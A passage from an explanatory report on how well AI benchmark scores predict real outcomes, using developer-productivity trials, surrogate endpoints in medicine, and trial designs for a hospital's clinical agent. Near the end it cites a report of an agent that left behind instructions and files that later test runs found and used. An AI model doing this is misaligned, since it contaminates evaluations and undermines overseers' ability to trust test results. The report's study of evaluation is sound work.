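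METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and its estimates went in the opposite direction. Tasks with AI took 18% less time among the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported these figures in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* but called them an unreliable guide to the current effect.

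Their main reason was that more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Of the developers who did join, between 30% and 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI.

If developers hold back tasks before the coin flip, the two conditions remain comparable, so the trial still gives an unbiased estimate for the tasks they submit. But they expect AI to help least on those tasks. Suppose that AI halves the time needed for a third of a developer's tasks and saves 10% on the others, and that all the tasks would take equally long without it. The average saving is 23%. If the developer holds back the tasks on which AI would halve the time, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. METR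 therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the benefit to these developers.

Dropping a task after the coin flip is a bigger problem, because it can leave different kinds of tasks in the two conditions. Some developers in the second trial were less likely to finish a task without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to that condition. If people abandon their longest tasks when they can't use AI, only the shorter ones remain in that condition, and AI looks less helpful than it is. In the 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues checked for this by repeating their analysis with only the developers who completed every assigned task. They found a 21% slowdown, close to the main result.

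These problems show up in how many people refused to join a trial, how many cases participants held back, and how many cases dropped out of each group after randomisation. A hospital trial could run into all of them if doctors came to rely on the agent and refused to work on a ward without it.

METR has since tried a design in which participants don't choose their task. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone spent eight hours speeding up the same script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Refusals were probably less of a problem because nobody had to work without AI. But the pilot compares a newer model with an older one,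 on a single task that the designers picked.

### Designers' choices of tasks, harness and scoring

Designers can favour one agent even if every agent attempts every task. Suppose that agents A and B can each solve half of a pool of 1,000 tasks, and that whether A solves a task is independent of whether B does. The designer runs A on every task, then keeps all the tasks it solves and a random half of those it fails. A designer might do this in good faith, using A to check that the tasks are solvable and suspecting that many of its failures are due to faulty tasks.

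| | Tasks in the pool | Tasks in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Both solve | 250 | 250 |
| Only A solves | 250 | 250 |
| Only B solves | 250 | 125 |
| Neither solves | 250 | 125 |
| Total | 1,000 | 750 |

A now solves 500 of the 750 tasks (67%) and B solves 375 (50%), although the two agents were equally good on the full pool.

This is selection bias, because A's success on a task influences whether the task enters the benchmark, and the score counts only tasks in the benchmark. If an evaluator randomly assigned each of the 750 tasks to one of the two agents, the expected scores would still be 67% and 50%.

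A's advantage over B shrinks as their abilities overlap more. If B solved exactly the same tasks as A, both would score 67%, but if B solved exactly the tasks that A fails, it would score 33%. Trying out tasks with one agent in this way therefore lowers the scores of the agents least like it and inflates the scores of similar ones, such as a new release of the same model.

The discarded tasks are the clearest sign of the bias. On the 250 tasks that the designer threw out, A would score 0% and B 50%. Anyone who knows the selection rule can also correct the scores by counting the tasks A failed in the benchmark twice, since each one represents two in the pool. A's score becomes 500 / (500 + 2 × 250) = 50%, and B's becomes (250 + 2 × 125) / 1,000 = 50%. An evaluator can check for the bias by asking the designer for the full pool and the rule, or by running both agents on tasks that someone else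 collected without testing any agent on them.

Running A again on the benchmark removes only the part of its advantage that was due to luck. If A had an even chance on every task in every run, it would score about 50% on a new run. If it reliably solves the same tasks and fails the rest, it will score 67% every time.

Designers can also influence the result through the harness and the budget. Zhang describes work by Hajimiri and colleagues in which the gains from augmenting a web-browsing agent as it worked could disappear once the plain agent got 15 steps instead of 10 and a trimmed description of each page. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from extra computation. Developers also have strong incentives to spend more on a test. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critiques of benchmarks, cites an estimate that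 OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark. A team's wealth can thus confound a comparison of models, as can its skill at writing harnesses. An evaluator can check for this by giving every agent the same limits, or by plotting each agent's score against the cost of running it.

Graders can also be biased toward an agent, like the GPT-4o-mini grader that ranked GPT-4o first. Experts can check for this by regrading a sample of attempts without knowing which agent made them. If the automatic grader's scores exceed the experts' by more for one agent than for the others, the ranking is suspect.

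Designers' choices also affect experiments with people. Becker and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment, where developers were 56% faster with AI, the task was to write a very basic web server in JavaScript. That task is unlike most software work and probably similar to much of the text the model learned from. The experiment also used an older model and less experienced developers than METR's did, so the task may explain only part of the difference between its 56% speed-up and METR's 19% slowdown.

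### Models trained for the test

A developer who knows what a benchmark looks like can train a model on similar material without showing it any benchmark questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They distinguish it from contamination, in which test questions get into the training data, and do not consider it misconduct. Training on the test task includes ordinary practices such as adding question-and-answer data to a model's training, or choosing the training data that gives the best benchmark results.

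They studied 56 language models on two benchmarks that were then prominent: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. To compare models from before and after November 2023, when developers' reports had begun to mention such practices, they fitted

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computation used in training, c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above chance, r is the accuracy of guessing, and N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the newer models' advantage at equal computation. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

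The researchers then trained every model on the same extra examples before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ became small and statistically indistinguishable from zero on both benchmarks. Rankings changed considerably. On GSM8K, models moved 7.7 places on average, and one moved 21.

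Two further experiments make the explanation more convincing. In the first, the researchers gave some older models the extra training but not others. This produced a gap much like the one between old and new models, and it closed when all the models got the same training. In the second, they changed the format of the questions. ARC and HellaSwag normally score a model by which answer it rates as the most likely continuation of the question, and in that format newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to choose one, as MMLU does, newer models did much better. Their advantage on MMLU went away when the researchers dropped the multiple-choice format. Practice at multiple choice would explain this pattern, which is hard to explain by memorisation of the questions.

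It is less clear from the results whether the newer models were better. On MMLU, much of their advantage seems to have been skill at a format few users care about. On GSM8K, the extra training was on mathematics problems, so it may have taught the older models something useful that the newer ones already knew. A buyer gets that knowledge with the model, but it confounds the comparison for anyone who credits the higher score to a better design or better use of computing power.

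These models and benchmarks are now outdated, and the adjustment is hard to repeat on current agents because it requires fine-tuning access to every model compared and enough suitable training data. But a test in one format can still miss knowledge that a test in another would reveal. The model in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) became competent at completing statements of fact after 70,000 training steps, at answering multiple-choice questions only after 99,000, and at verifying facts much later still.

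Researchers studying agents have mostly looked for copied tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 items from benchmarks that include Terminal-Bench and tau2-bench for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This thorough check for reused questions can't rule out training on the same kind of task, which produced the gaps that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes another problem that comparing texts would miss. A developer who repeatedly tests an agent on the same held-out tasks, and keeps the changes that raise the score, gradually fits the agent to those tasks even if none of them is in the training data.

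An agent's lead may come from preparation for the test if it shrinks when the tasks are new, or when their format changes but their content does not. The hospital cannot retrain the vendor's agent, but it can take cases from its own recent records, written the way its doctors write them, and see whether the agent still beats its rivals. If the vendor's 90% falls to 70% while a rival's score stays the same, much of the original lead probably came from preparation for the test.

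### Users and sites that choose their own agent

Once an agent is in use, people often decide when to use it based on how difficult the case is. The resulting confounding by indication makes an agent look harmful if doctors use it mainly for patients who puzzle them. An agent that gives useless advice will appear to save lives if doctors use it mainly for routine cases because they trust their own judgment on the hard ones.

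The agent can make such choices too. Some agents have a library of skills (written procedures for particular kinds of task) and retrieve one only on some tasks. Zhang discusses a study by Cho and Park in which the agent succeeded more often on tasks where it retrieved a skill than on tasks where it did not. Yet when they reran the retrieval tasks with skills switched off, the agent did better. As a hypothetical example, suppose that without skills the agent would solve 80% of the tasks on which it normally retrieves one and 50% of the rest, and that retrieving a skill lowers the 80% to 75%. Comparing the two groups of tasks would make skills appear to raise the agent's success rate by 25 points, when they lower its success rate on the retrieval tasks by five.

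Rerunning the same tasks with the feature off is a good check for difficulty, because it shows how well the agent would have done on each of the two groups of tasks without it. Zhang warns that this still does not give a clean estimate of the effect of retrieving a skill. An agent's behaviour varies between runs, and it may look up a skill mainly in runs that are already going badly. The safest comparison uses every task, with the library available in one set of runs and unavailable in the other. For the hospital, this means comparing all patients on wards with and without the agent, whether or not a doctor opened it.

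The same problem arises between hospitals, because those that buy agents may also give better care in other ways. If their doctors use the agent on the hardest patients, the better care can hide the effect of case difficulty, since the two biases work in opposite directions. A finding of no difference is therefore no more trustworthy than a finding of a large one.

The most useful sign of a common cause is a difference in results that the agent could not have influenced. If the adopting hospitals already had lower mortality in the year before they installed the agent, something else explains at least part of the gap. The same is true if fewer of their patients died within an hour of admission, before anyone could have acted on the agent's advice. Similar results across hospitals on these measures are reassuring but do not rule out a common cause, since some factors, such as the quality of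 follow-up care, affect only later deaths.

When the outcome is users' own opinion, their enthusiasm is a common cause, because enthusiasts are more likely both to use an agent and to report that it helped. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, people estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work as of March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined, and METR suspects that they had in mind earlier findings about the gap between perceived and actual gains. In the 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so an evaluator has good reason to measure time, errors or deaths instead of asking users.

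Analysts can try to correct for doctors choosing when to use the agent, but only if they have a record of what influenced those choices. The hospital can make inexpensive arrangements to collect one before it installs the agent. The software could ask doctors for a one-line reason whenever they open the agent or dismiss its advice, and record how ill they judged the patient to be before they saw that advice.

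## What must hold for a score to predict an outcome

Before a trial, the hospital has the vendor's score but no death rates to compare. It could treat the score as a surrogate for deaths, as drug developers measure blood pressure for a few months instead of waiting years to count strokes. Two links then have to hold. A higher score must lead doctors to make more correct diagnoses on the ward, and more correct diagnoses must lead to fewer deaths. Medical statisticians have studied the second link for decades, and several recent studies of language models bear on the first.

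### Prentice's criterion

Suppose that doctors on the wards now reach the right diagnosis for 70% of patients, and that they would reach it for 80% with the agent. Mortality is 5% after a right diagnosis and 15% after a wrong one. The predicted mortality is then

without the agent: 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% = 8.0%

with the agent: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7.0%

The agent appears to prevent one death per hundred patients, assuming that the 5% and 15% figures in the second line stay the same once wards start using it. Those figures come from wards that did not have the agent.

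Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, turned this assumption into a criterion. He wanted a surrogate to support a valid test of whether a treatment affects the outcome at all, so that a treatment with no effect on the surrogate would have none on the outcome either. He stated the criterion for death rates over time. For death within 90 days, with A for the agent, S for the surrogate and Y for death, a simpler version is

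P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

In words, once we know whether a patient's diagnosis was right, knowing whether the ward had the agent tells us nothing more about the patient's risk of death. Prentice also required the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome, so that P(Y | S) differs from P(Y). When the criterion holds,

P(Y | A) = Σₛ P(Y | S = s) · P(S = s | A)

and the agent can change mortality only by changing how many diagnoses are right. The hospital's prediction is this formula with two values of s.

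The criterion is hard to meet. Prentice discussed whether trials of breast cancer screening could count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis had almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, yet narrow enough that screening made no further difference to women who had one. "Right diagnosis" has a similar problem on the wards, because an agent that also suggests drugs and doses can help or harm patients whose diagnosis was already right.

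A surrogate is also valid only for particular comparisons. Prentice thought blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, diagnostic accuracy might be an adequate surrogate for choosing between two agents that work alike, but a poor one for deciding whether to use an agent at all. Two similar agents may cause the same delays and distractions, which wouldn't affect which agent is better but would affect whether using either is better than using none.

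### How a better score can go with more deaths

Suppose that doctors with the agent wait for its answer before they start treatment, and that the delay adds 1.5 percentage points to every patient's risk of death. Mortality is now 6.5% after a right diagnosis and 16.5% after a wrong one, so overall it is

0.8 × 6.5% + 0.2 × 16.5% = 8.5%

The agent improves diagnosis, and patients with a correct diagnosis are still much more likely to survive, yet the agent raises mortality from 8.0% to 8.5%. Chen, Geng and Jia named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007). If the delay had added one percentage point to mortality, it would have exactly cancelled the benefit. Measuring diagnoses more carefully, or in more patients, would not reveal the harm, because the delay does not affect diagnoses.

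The paradox needs some harm that bypasses the surrogate, or something else that breaks the link. Even without these, a strong correlation between surrogate and outcome can exaggerate a benefit. Misdiagnosed patients may die more often mainly because puzzling cases tend to be serious. Suppose that correcting a wrong diagnosis lowers a patient's risk of death only from 15% to 13%, and that the rest of the gap between misdiagnosed and correctly diagnosed patients reflects how ill they were. If doctors using the agent correctly diagnose ten more patients per hundred, mortality then falls from 8.0% to 7.8%, a fifth of the predicted benefit. With the delay as well, mortality would be 9.3%. Case severity is again a common cause, but here of the surrogate and the outcome, so assigning the agent at random does not remove severity's effect on the correlation between them.

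Averaging can produce the paradox even when the whole effect on the outcome goes through the surrogate. Suppose that graders give full credit for right advice, half credit for nearly right advice and none for dangerously wrong advice, and that mortality depends only on this grade.

| Advice | Credit | Mortality | Share without agent | Share with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 4% | 50% | 80% |
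| Nearly right | 0.5 | 6% | 45% | 10% |
| Dangerously wrong | 0 | 30% | 5% | 10% |

The agent raises the average credit from 72.5% to 85%, but it also raises mortality from 6.2% to 6.8%. Prentice's criterion holds for the three grades, but the average does not show that dangerous errors doubled. Chen and colleagues showed more generally that surrogates can satisfy several formal criteria and still allow the paradox. A buyer can guard against this version of the paradox by asking for the rate of dangerous errors separately from the score.

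### The arrhythmia trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate outcome in medicine involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. Heart attack survivors often have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those with more of them have a higher risk of sudden death. Some drugs suppress these beats well. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020), in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, write that doctors came to prescribe such drugs to hundreds of thousands of patients a year because of that effect.

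The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives. The investigators recruited survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but mild or no symptoms (*Preliminary report*, 1989). They first gave each patient one or more of three drugs to see whether any suppressed the beats. A drug did so for 1,727 of the 2,309 patients (75%). The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to continue with an active drug or switch to a placebo.

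| Average of 10 months' follow-up | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |

The investigators stopped the part of the trial that used these two drugs. Journal Watch reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

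The trial randomised only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, so a failure to improve the surrogate can't explain the deaths. The drugs increased deaths from arrhythmia, the kind they were supposed to prevent, so the harm was not just a separate side effect. Researchers with records of a million untreated survivors would have found the same correlation between extra beats and sudden death, but could not have learned from it that the drugs would increase deaths.

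DeMets and colleagues name two requirements for a valid surrogate. It must correlate strongly with the outcome, and the treatment's effect on it must capture the treatment's whole net effect on the outcome. The extra beats correlated with the outcome strongly enough to persuade many doctors.

### Members of the public with three language models

The arrhythmia drugs at least improved the surrogate in the patients who took them. A benchmark is further removed from outcomes because it scores an agent before any patient or doctor has used it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how models that score well perform once people use them, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

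Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home. For each, they agreed on the best course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions that led them to choose it. Each group supplied 600 responses.

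| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the model users' odds of naming a relevant condition (interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, these results estimate the causal effect of offering people a model, and they show no benefit on either task.

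Much of the loss happened in conversation. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the exchanges, well below their scores on the full scenario. The researchers read 30 of the exchanges and found that 16 participants had left out important information in their first message. Models were also sensitive to small differences in wording. Two people described a severe headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario meant bleeding around the brain, but only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

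Participants then left out more of the right answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per exchange, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were relevant, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the same model on the same scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time,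 but they did well on different scenarios than people did.

The order of the models changed from one measure to the next. When the models worked alone, Llama 3 was best at naming conditions and Command R+ was worst. In conversation, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, yet its users ended up listing the fewest relevant conditions. With three models and overlapping intervals, chance could explain much of this. Even so, these results give little support for shortlisting models by score alone.

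The study's participants were not ill, so they had neither real symptoms nor a real reason to take care. The models date from 2024 and are well out of date. Newer ones would probably do better alone and may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear how much users would benefit. The participants were also members of the public, whereas the hospital's users are doctors, who know which symptoms to report. The hospital therefore can't apply the study's numbers to its own case, but it can use the same method, which needed no patients and put nobody at risk.

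### Where the 61 points went

A more realistic benchmark might have predicted the fall from 95% to 34%. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the fall a better benchmark could have predicted. They started from the models' performance on the doctors' scenarios and changed one condition at a time.

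| Condition | Success at naming a condition | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write the query, and the model answers once | 95% | |
| Patients write the query, and the model answers once | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients and model exchange several messages | 64% | 19 points |
| Patients give the final answer | 34% | 30 points |

The first two changes concern what Raman and colleagues call task assumptions, which hold that the benchmark's conversations resemble those in use. An evaluator can test them by collecting real conversations and comparing them with the benchmark's. Formally, the hypothesis is that pairs (x, y) of a prompt and a response have the same joint distribution in the benchmark and in deployment. If they do not, the designer can add patients' own messages and longer exchanges to the benchmark. This would not improve the models, but it would lower their score to about 64%, which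 more accurately reflects how they perform in use.

Outcome assumptions concern what happens outside the conversation. The benchmark treated the model's answer as the final decision, but in the study a person made that decision. A transcript can contain a perfect recommendation without showing whether the reader followed it. Changing the prompts or the grading would not supply this information, so someone has to observe people making decisions. Observation is also needed to test the further assumption that better decisions lead to better health. This study did not test that assumption, so the remaining 34% is not a health outcome either.

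Raman and colleagues conclude that the task and outcome gaps are about equal, at 31 and 30 points, but this split depends on the order of the steps. Participants kept 34/64, or about 53%, of the answers that models got right in conversation. If we assume for simplicity that they would have kept the same share whatever the conversation was like, and put this step first, success falls from 95% to about 50%. That is a loss of 45 points, which leaves 16 for the two task steps. The outcome gap is then nearly three times the task gap, even though the models and the people are the same.

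The order of the two task steps also matters. If the first message contains everything a doctor would include, a longer exchange may lower accuracy very little, so testing longer exchanges before patient-written queries might have attributed most of the 31 points to the queries. The total would still be 31, since both orders start at 95% and end at 64%. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition depends on the order, and offer it as a rough way of ranking assumptions. Proportions are a little more stable. Under the simple assumption above, the conversation loses about a third of the right answers and the users lose nearly half of the rest, in either order.

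Raman and colleagues propose evaluating in stages. Benchmark designers would publish a card stating who wrote the cases, whether each case contains all the information needed, whether the exchange has one turn or several, whether the model's output counts as the final decision, and what outcome the score measures. A buyer would compare these answers with the setting where the agent will be used, test the task assumptions on a sample of real conversations, and then run behavioural studies or randomised trials on the outcome assumptions that matter most. Raman and colleagues have not yet shown that the cards improve anyone's decisions, but the vendor of the hospital's agent should be able to answer all the questions in an afternoon.

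A hospital can sometimes make an assumption true instead of testing it. If doctors overlook the agent's warnings about drug interactions, the hospital could require them to accept or reject each warning before they prescribe. This would bring practice closer to the benchmark, but it would also change the intervention being evaluated, and the extra step could cause delays.

### How a surrogate earns trust across many trials

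One trial that measures both the score and deaths can show that they moved together once. To learn whether effects on a surrogate *predict* effects on the outcome, researchers need many trials. For each trial *i*, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and its effect on the outcome, βᵢ, and fit a line through the pairs:

βᵢ = a + b·αᵢ + error

The R² of this line is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects account for. If it is close to 1, a new trial that measures only the surrogate gives a good forecast of the effect on the outcome.

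In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) call this trial-level surrogacy. They distinguish it from individual-level surrogacy, which means only that patients who do better on the surrogate also do better on the outcome. Their examples from cancer research show how much the two can differ.

| Surrogate and outcome | Trials | Patients | Trial-level R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
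| Breast cancer: no tumour left at surgery, for survival without relapse or similar events | 12 | 11,955 | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
| HER2-positive breast cancer: survival without disease, for overall survival | 8 | 21,480 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Advanced colorectal cancer: survival without progression, for overall survival (earlier trials) | 10 | 1,744 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
| The same surrogate and outcome (later analysis) | 22 | 16,762 | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |

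In the first row, patients whose tumour had disappeared by the time of surgery had less than half the hazard of relapse or death of the other patients (hazard ratio 0.44). A doctor can reasonably use this to tell a patient their likely outcome. But how much a *drug* increased the share of such patients barely predicted its effect on relapse and death. A good surrogate, like the one in the second row, can give results years earlier. In those trials it took about 13 years for 20% of patients to die, but only about six for 20% to relapse or die.

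The fall from 0.98 to 0.46 is the most relevant to AI. Buyse and colleagues point out that the surrogate worked well when patients had few options after their cancer progressed. Later patients could get other effective treatments at that point, which weakened the link between progression and death. Similarly, if a hospital's wards become better at catching wrong diagnoses on the second day, a better first diagnosis will save fewer lives than it used to. Buyse and colleagues also warn that a validated surrogate may fail for a drug that works in a new way, and DeMets and colleagues add that it may not even hold for another drug of the same class. Developers replace their models several times a year, so a link established with last year's agents might not hold for this year's.

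Statisticians have begun to estimate this risk directly. In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) start from one completed study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. They let the relation between the two in a new study differ from that in the completed study by a controlled amount, then calculate how likely a treatment in the new study is to do harm even though it improves the surrogate. In *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, Hsiao and Parast (2026) extend the method to several completed studies. Both versions need at least one earlier study that measured outcomes.

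### What evidence exists for AI

The closest work on AI comes from Spotify. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, asks when a company can release a change to a product based on a language model without an A/B test, a randomised comparison on live users. He notes that Prentice's criterion does not naturally apply here, because it requires the surrogate and the outcome to be measured on the same unit, while a benchmark scores a model's outputs and the outcome is measured on users. Neither kind of surrogacy guarantees the other, either. The company therefore needs a record of past changes, with each change's effect on the score and on users.

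Noise in these records can hide a real link. In Schultzberg's running example, an invented customer service agent with 200 past changes, the true R² is 0.6. Random error in the measured scores multiplies it by 0.8 and error in the A/B tests by 0.5, so the company would see

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

Analysts can correct for this if they know how noisy each estimate was. Even then, a score with an R² of 0.6 often leaves it unclear whether a change helps users. Under the normal model that Schultzberg uses, 43% of changes in the example do not help users. If a change raises the score by one percentage point, the chance that it does not help is still 33%. The score has to rise by about 3.8 points before that chance drops to 5%.

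His real data were less encouraging than his example. Across 183 interventions from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of A/B tests from a media website, he found only a weak relationship between effects on the evaluation and effects on the online outcome, although both were measured precisely. His rule assigned all 183 to an A/B test. One archive from one kind of product provides little evidence about clinical agents, but he did attempt the right comparison.

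Once a company stops testing the changes that score well, it cannot tell whether the score still predicts outcomes. Schultzberg proposes A/B testing a random sample of those changes anyway. He adds that a biased grader, like those described earlier, can make a harmful change look like an improvement.

There seems to be no comparable collection for clinical agents and mortality, and Raman and colleagues still list a database of language model trials among the things the field needs. Building one would be slow because mortality is a noisy measure. Suppose that agents' true effects on mortality have a standard deviation of half a percentage point, around a baseline of 8%. In trials with 1,000 patients in each group, random error would multiply the observed R² by about 0.15, so even a perfect surrogate would look like a weak predictor. With 10,000 patients in each group, the factor would be about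 0.63. Each of the few existing trials of deployed agents is therefore useful on its own, but together they can't yet validate a benchmark.

### Benchmarks as a filter

Benchmarks are still needed. Raman and colleagues call them necessary for evaluating medical models, and DeMets and colleagues accept unvalidated measures as the main result of early trials, which test whether a drug has any biological effect. A benchmark can serve a similar purpose for an agent. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) cite research in which changes to models and training methods that raised scores on several benchmarks also tended to help on new, real-world tasks. They argue that a score can support a modest claim even when it can't support a more ambitious one. Success at Mathematical Olympiad problems is fair evidence that a system can answer textbook questions in linear algebra,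 but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert.

Using a score to filter out agents also takes less evidence than using it to approve them, because wrongly rejecting an agent does less harm. The hospital would lose a possible benefit and could try another agent, whereas patients may die if it installs the wrong one. In Schultzberg's example, a company that will accept only a 5% chance of discarding a useful change has to see the score fall by about 3.9 points before discarding it. If the company will accept a 30% chance, a fall of about 1.3 points is enough.

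Failure on a benchmark is often more informative than success. An agent that recommends a dangerous dose in one out of ten simple written cases is unlikely to be safe on a busy ward, and a hospital can reject it without exposing anyone to it. But a good score is not always necessary for an agent to help. An agent with mediocre diagnoses might still save lives by reminding doctors to check for sepsis, and a benchmark of diagnoses would screen it out. The hospital can reduce this risk by choosing tests that match how it expects the agent to help, setting a minimum standard on dangerous errors, and letting several agents that meet that standard go on to tests with its own doctors.

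## Choosing how to randomise the agent

Suppose one agent has passed the hospital's tests, and the hospital wants to know whether it saves lives. Any randomisation would remove confounding, but the hospital still has to decide what to randomise, in what order, and against which alternative. These decisions determine which effect the trial estimates and can change the number of patients required by a factor of twenty.

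### Patients, doctors, wards or hospitals

Randomising by patient requires the fewest patients. At each admission, the software assigns the patient to one of two groups with equal probability, and the agent gives advice on patients in only one group. Each doctor treats patients in both groups, so differences between doctors largely cancel out.

But doctors learn from the agent. If it keeps reminding a doctor to check kidney function before she prescribes a certain antibiotic, she will soon do it for all her patients, including those in the control group. Suppose the agent lowers mortality from 10% to 9% among the patients it advises on, and doctors pass on 40% of that benefit to their other patients. Mortality in the control group then falls to 9.6%, and the measured reduction is 0.6 percentage points instead of one.

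Interference can also exaggerate a benefit. If the agent prompts doctors to order more scans and the scanner is already busy, control patients wait longer and some do worse. Their worse outcomes make the agent look more beneficial, but this part of its apparent advantage would disappear once every patient had the agent.

Randomising larger units keeps more of the spill-over inside one group. Randomising doctors stops a doctor's habits from reaching control patients directly, but colleagues still talk and hand patients over to each other. Because several doctors may treat one patient, the protocol must also say whose assignment counts (the admitting doctor's, for example). Randomising wards contains habits that spread within a team, except those of doctors who rotate, but it does not prevent spill-over through the shared scanner. Randomising whole hospitals contains nearly all spill-over,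 but few trials can recruit enough of them. A sensible choice is the smallest unit that lets little spill over to other units. The hospital can judge this beforehand from its rotas, patient-transfer records and a list of the equipment that wards share.

Shared software can also let one run affect another. In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) replayed pairs of agent runs with fixed actions. Run A asked a service to store a value, sometimes after a delay, and run B then started a fresh task that used the same service. When the runs shared storage, A changed B's score in 150 of 200 pairs, which was every pair with a delay. When each run had separate storage, or a verified reset came between runs, A changed B's score in none of the 200. Casheekar and Tangirala built the delays in, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. They also cite a UK AI Security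 Institute report of an agent that left behind instructions and files, which later test runs found and used.

A clinical agent that remembers past cases could connect wards in a similar way. Doctors' corrections on one ward would improve its advice on another, so its effect would depend on how many wards had it.

### Parallel groups, crossover or stepped rollout

In a parallel trial, half the wards have the agent for the whole year and half do not. Flu seasons and new drugs affect both groups at the same time, and the analysis is simple. The main drawback is that lasting differences between wards add noise.

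A crossover trial removes much of that noise. Each ward spends six months with the agent and six months without it, in random order, so the analyst can compare each ward with itself. This works only if doctors return to their old habits when the agent is removed. If they learned from the agent, they will keep some of the benefit and the trial will underestimate its effect, whereas doctors who came to rely on it may do worse than before, which inflates the estimate. Drug trials leave a gap between periods so that the first drug can clear the body, but nobody knows how long doctors take to forget what they learned from an agent. Crossover therefore seems better suited to comparing two similar agents than to comparing an agent with none.

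A stepped rollout (a "stepped-wedge" trial) starts with no wards using the agent and adds wards in random order until all of them use it. Managers often like this design because they would install the software gradually anyway. Its weakness is that wards have the agent mostly in the later months. Suppose mortality is falling by half a point each period for other reasons, and the agent has no effect on it. Bold figures show periods with the agent.

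| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wards in group 1 | 10% | **9.5%** | **9%** | **8.5%** | **8%** |
| Wards in group 2 | 10% | 9.5% | **9%** | **8.5%** | **8%** |
| Wards in group 3 | 10% | 9.5% | 9% | **8.5%** | **8%** |
| Wards in group 4 | 10% | 9.5% | 9% | 8.5% | **8%** |

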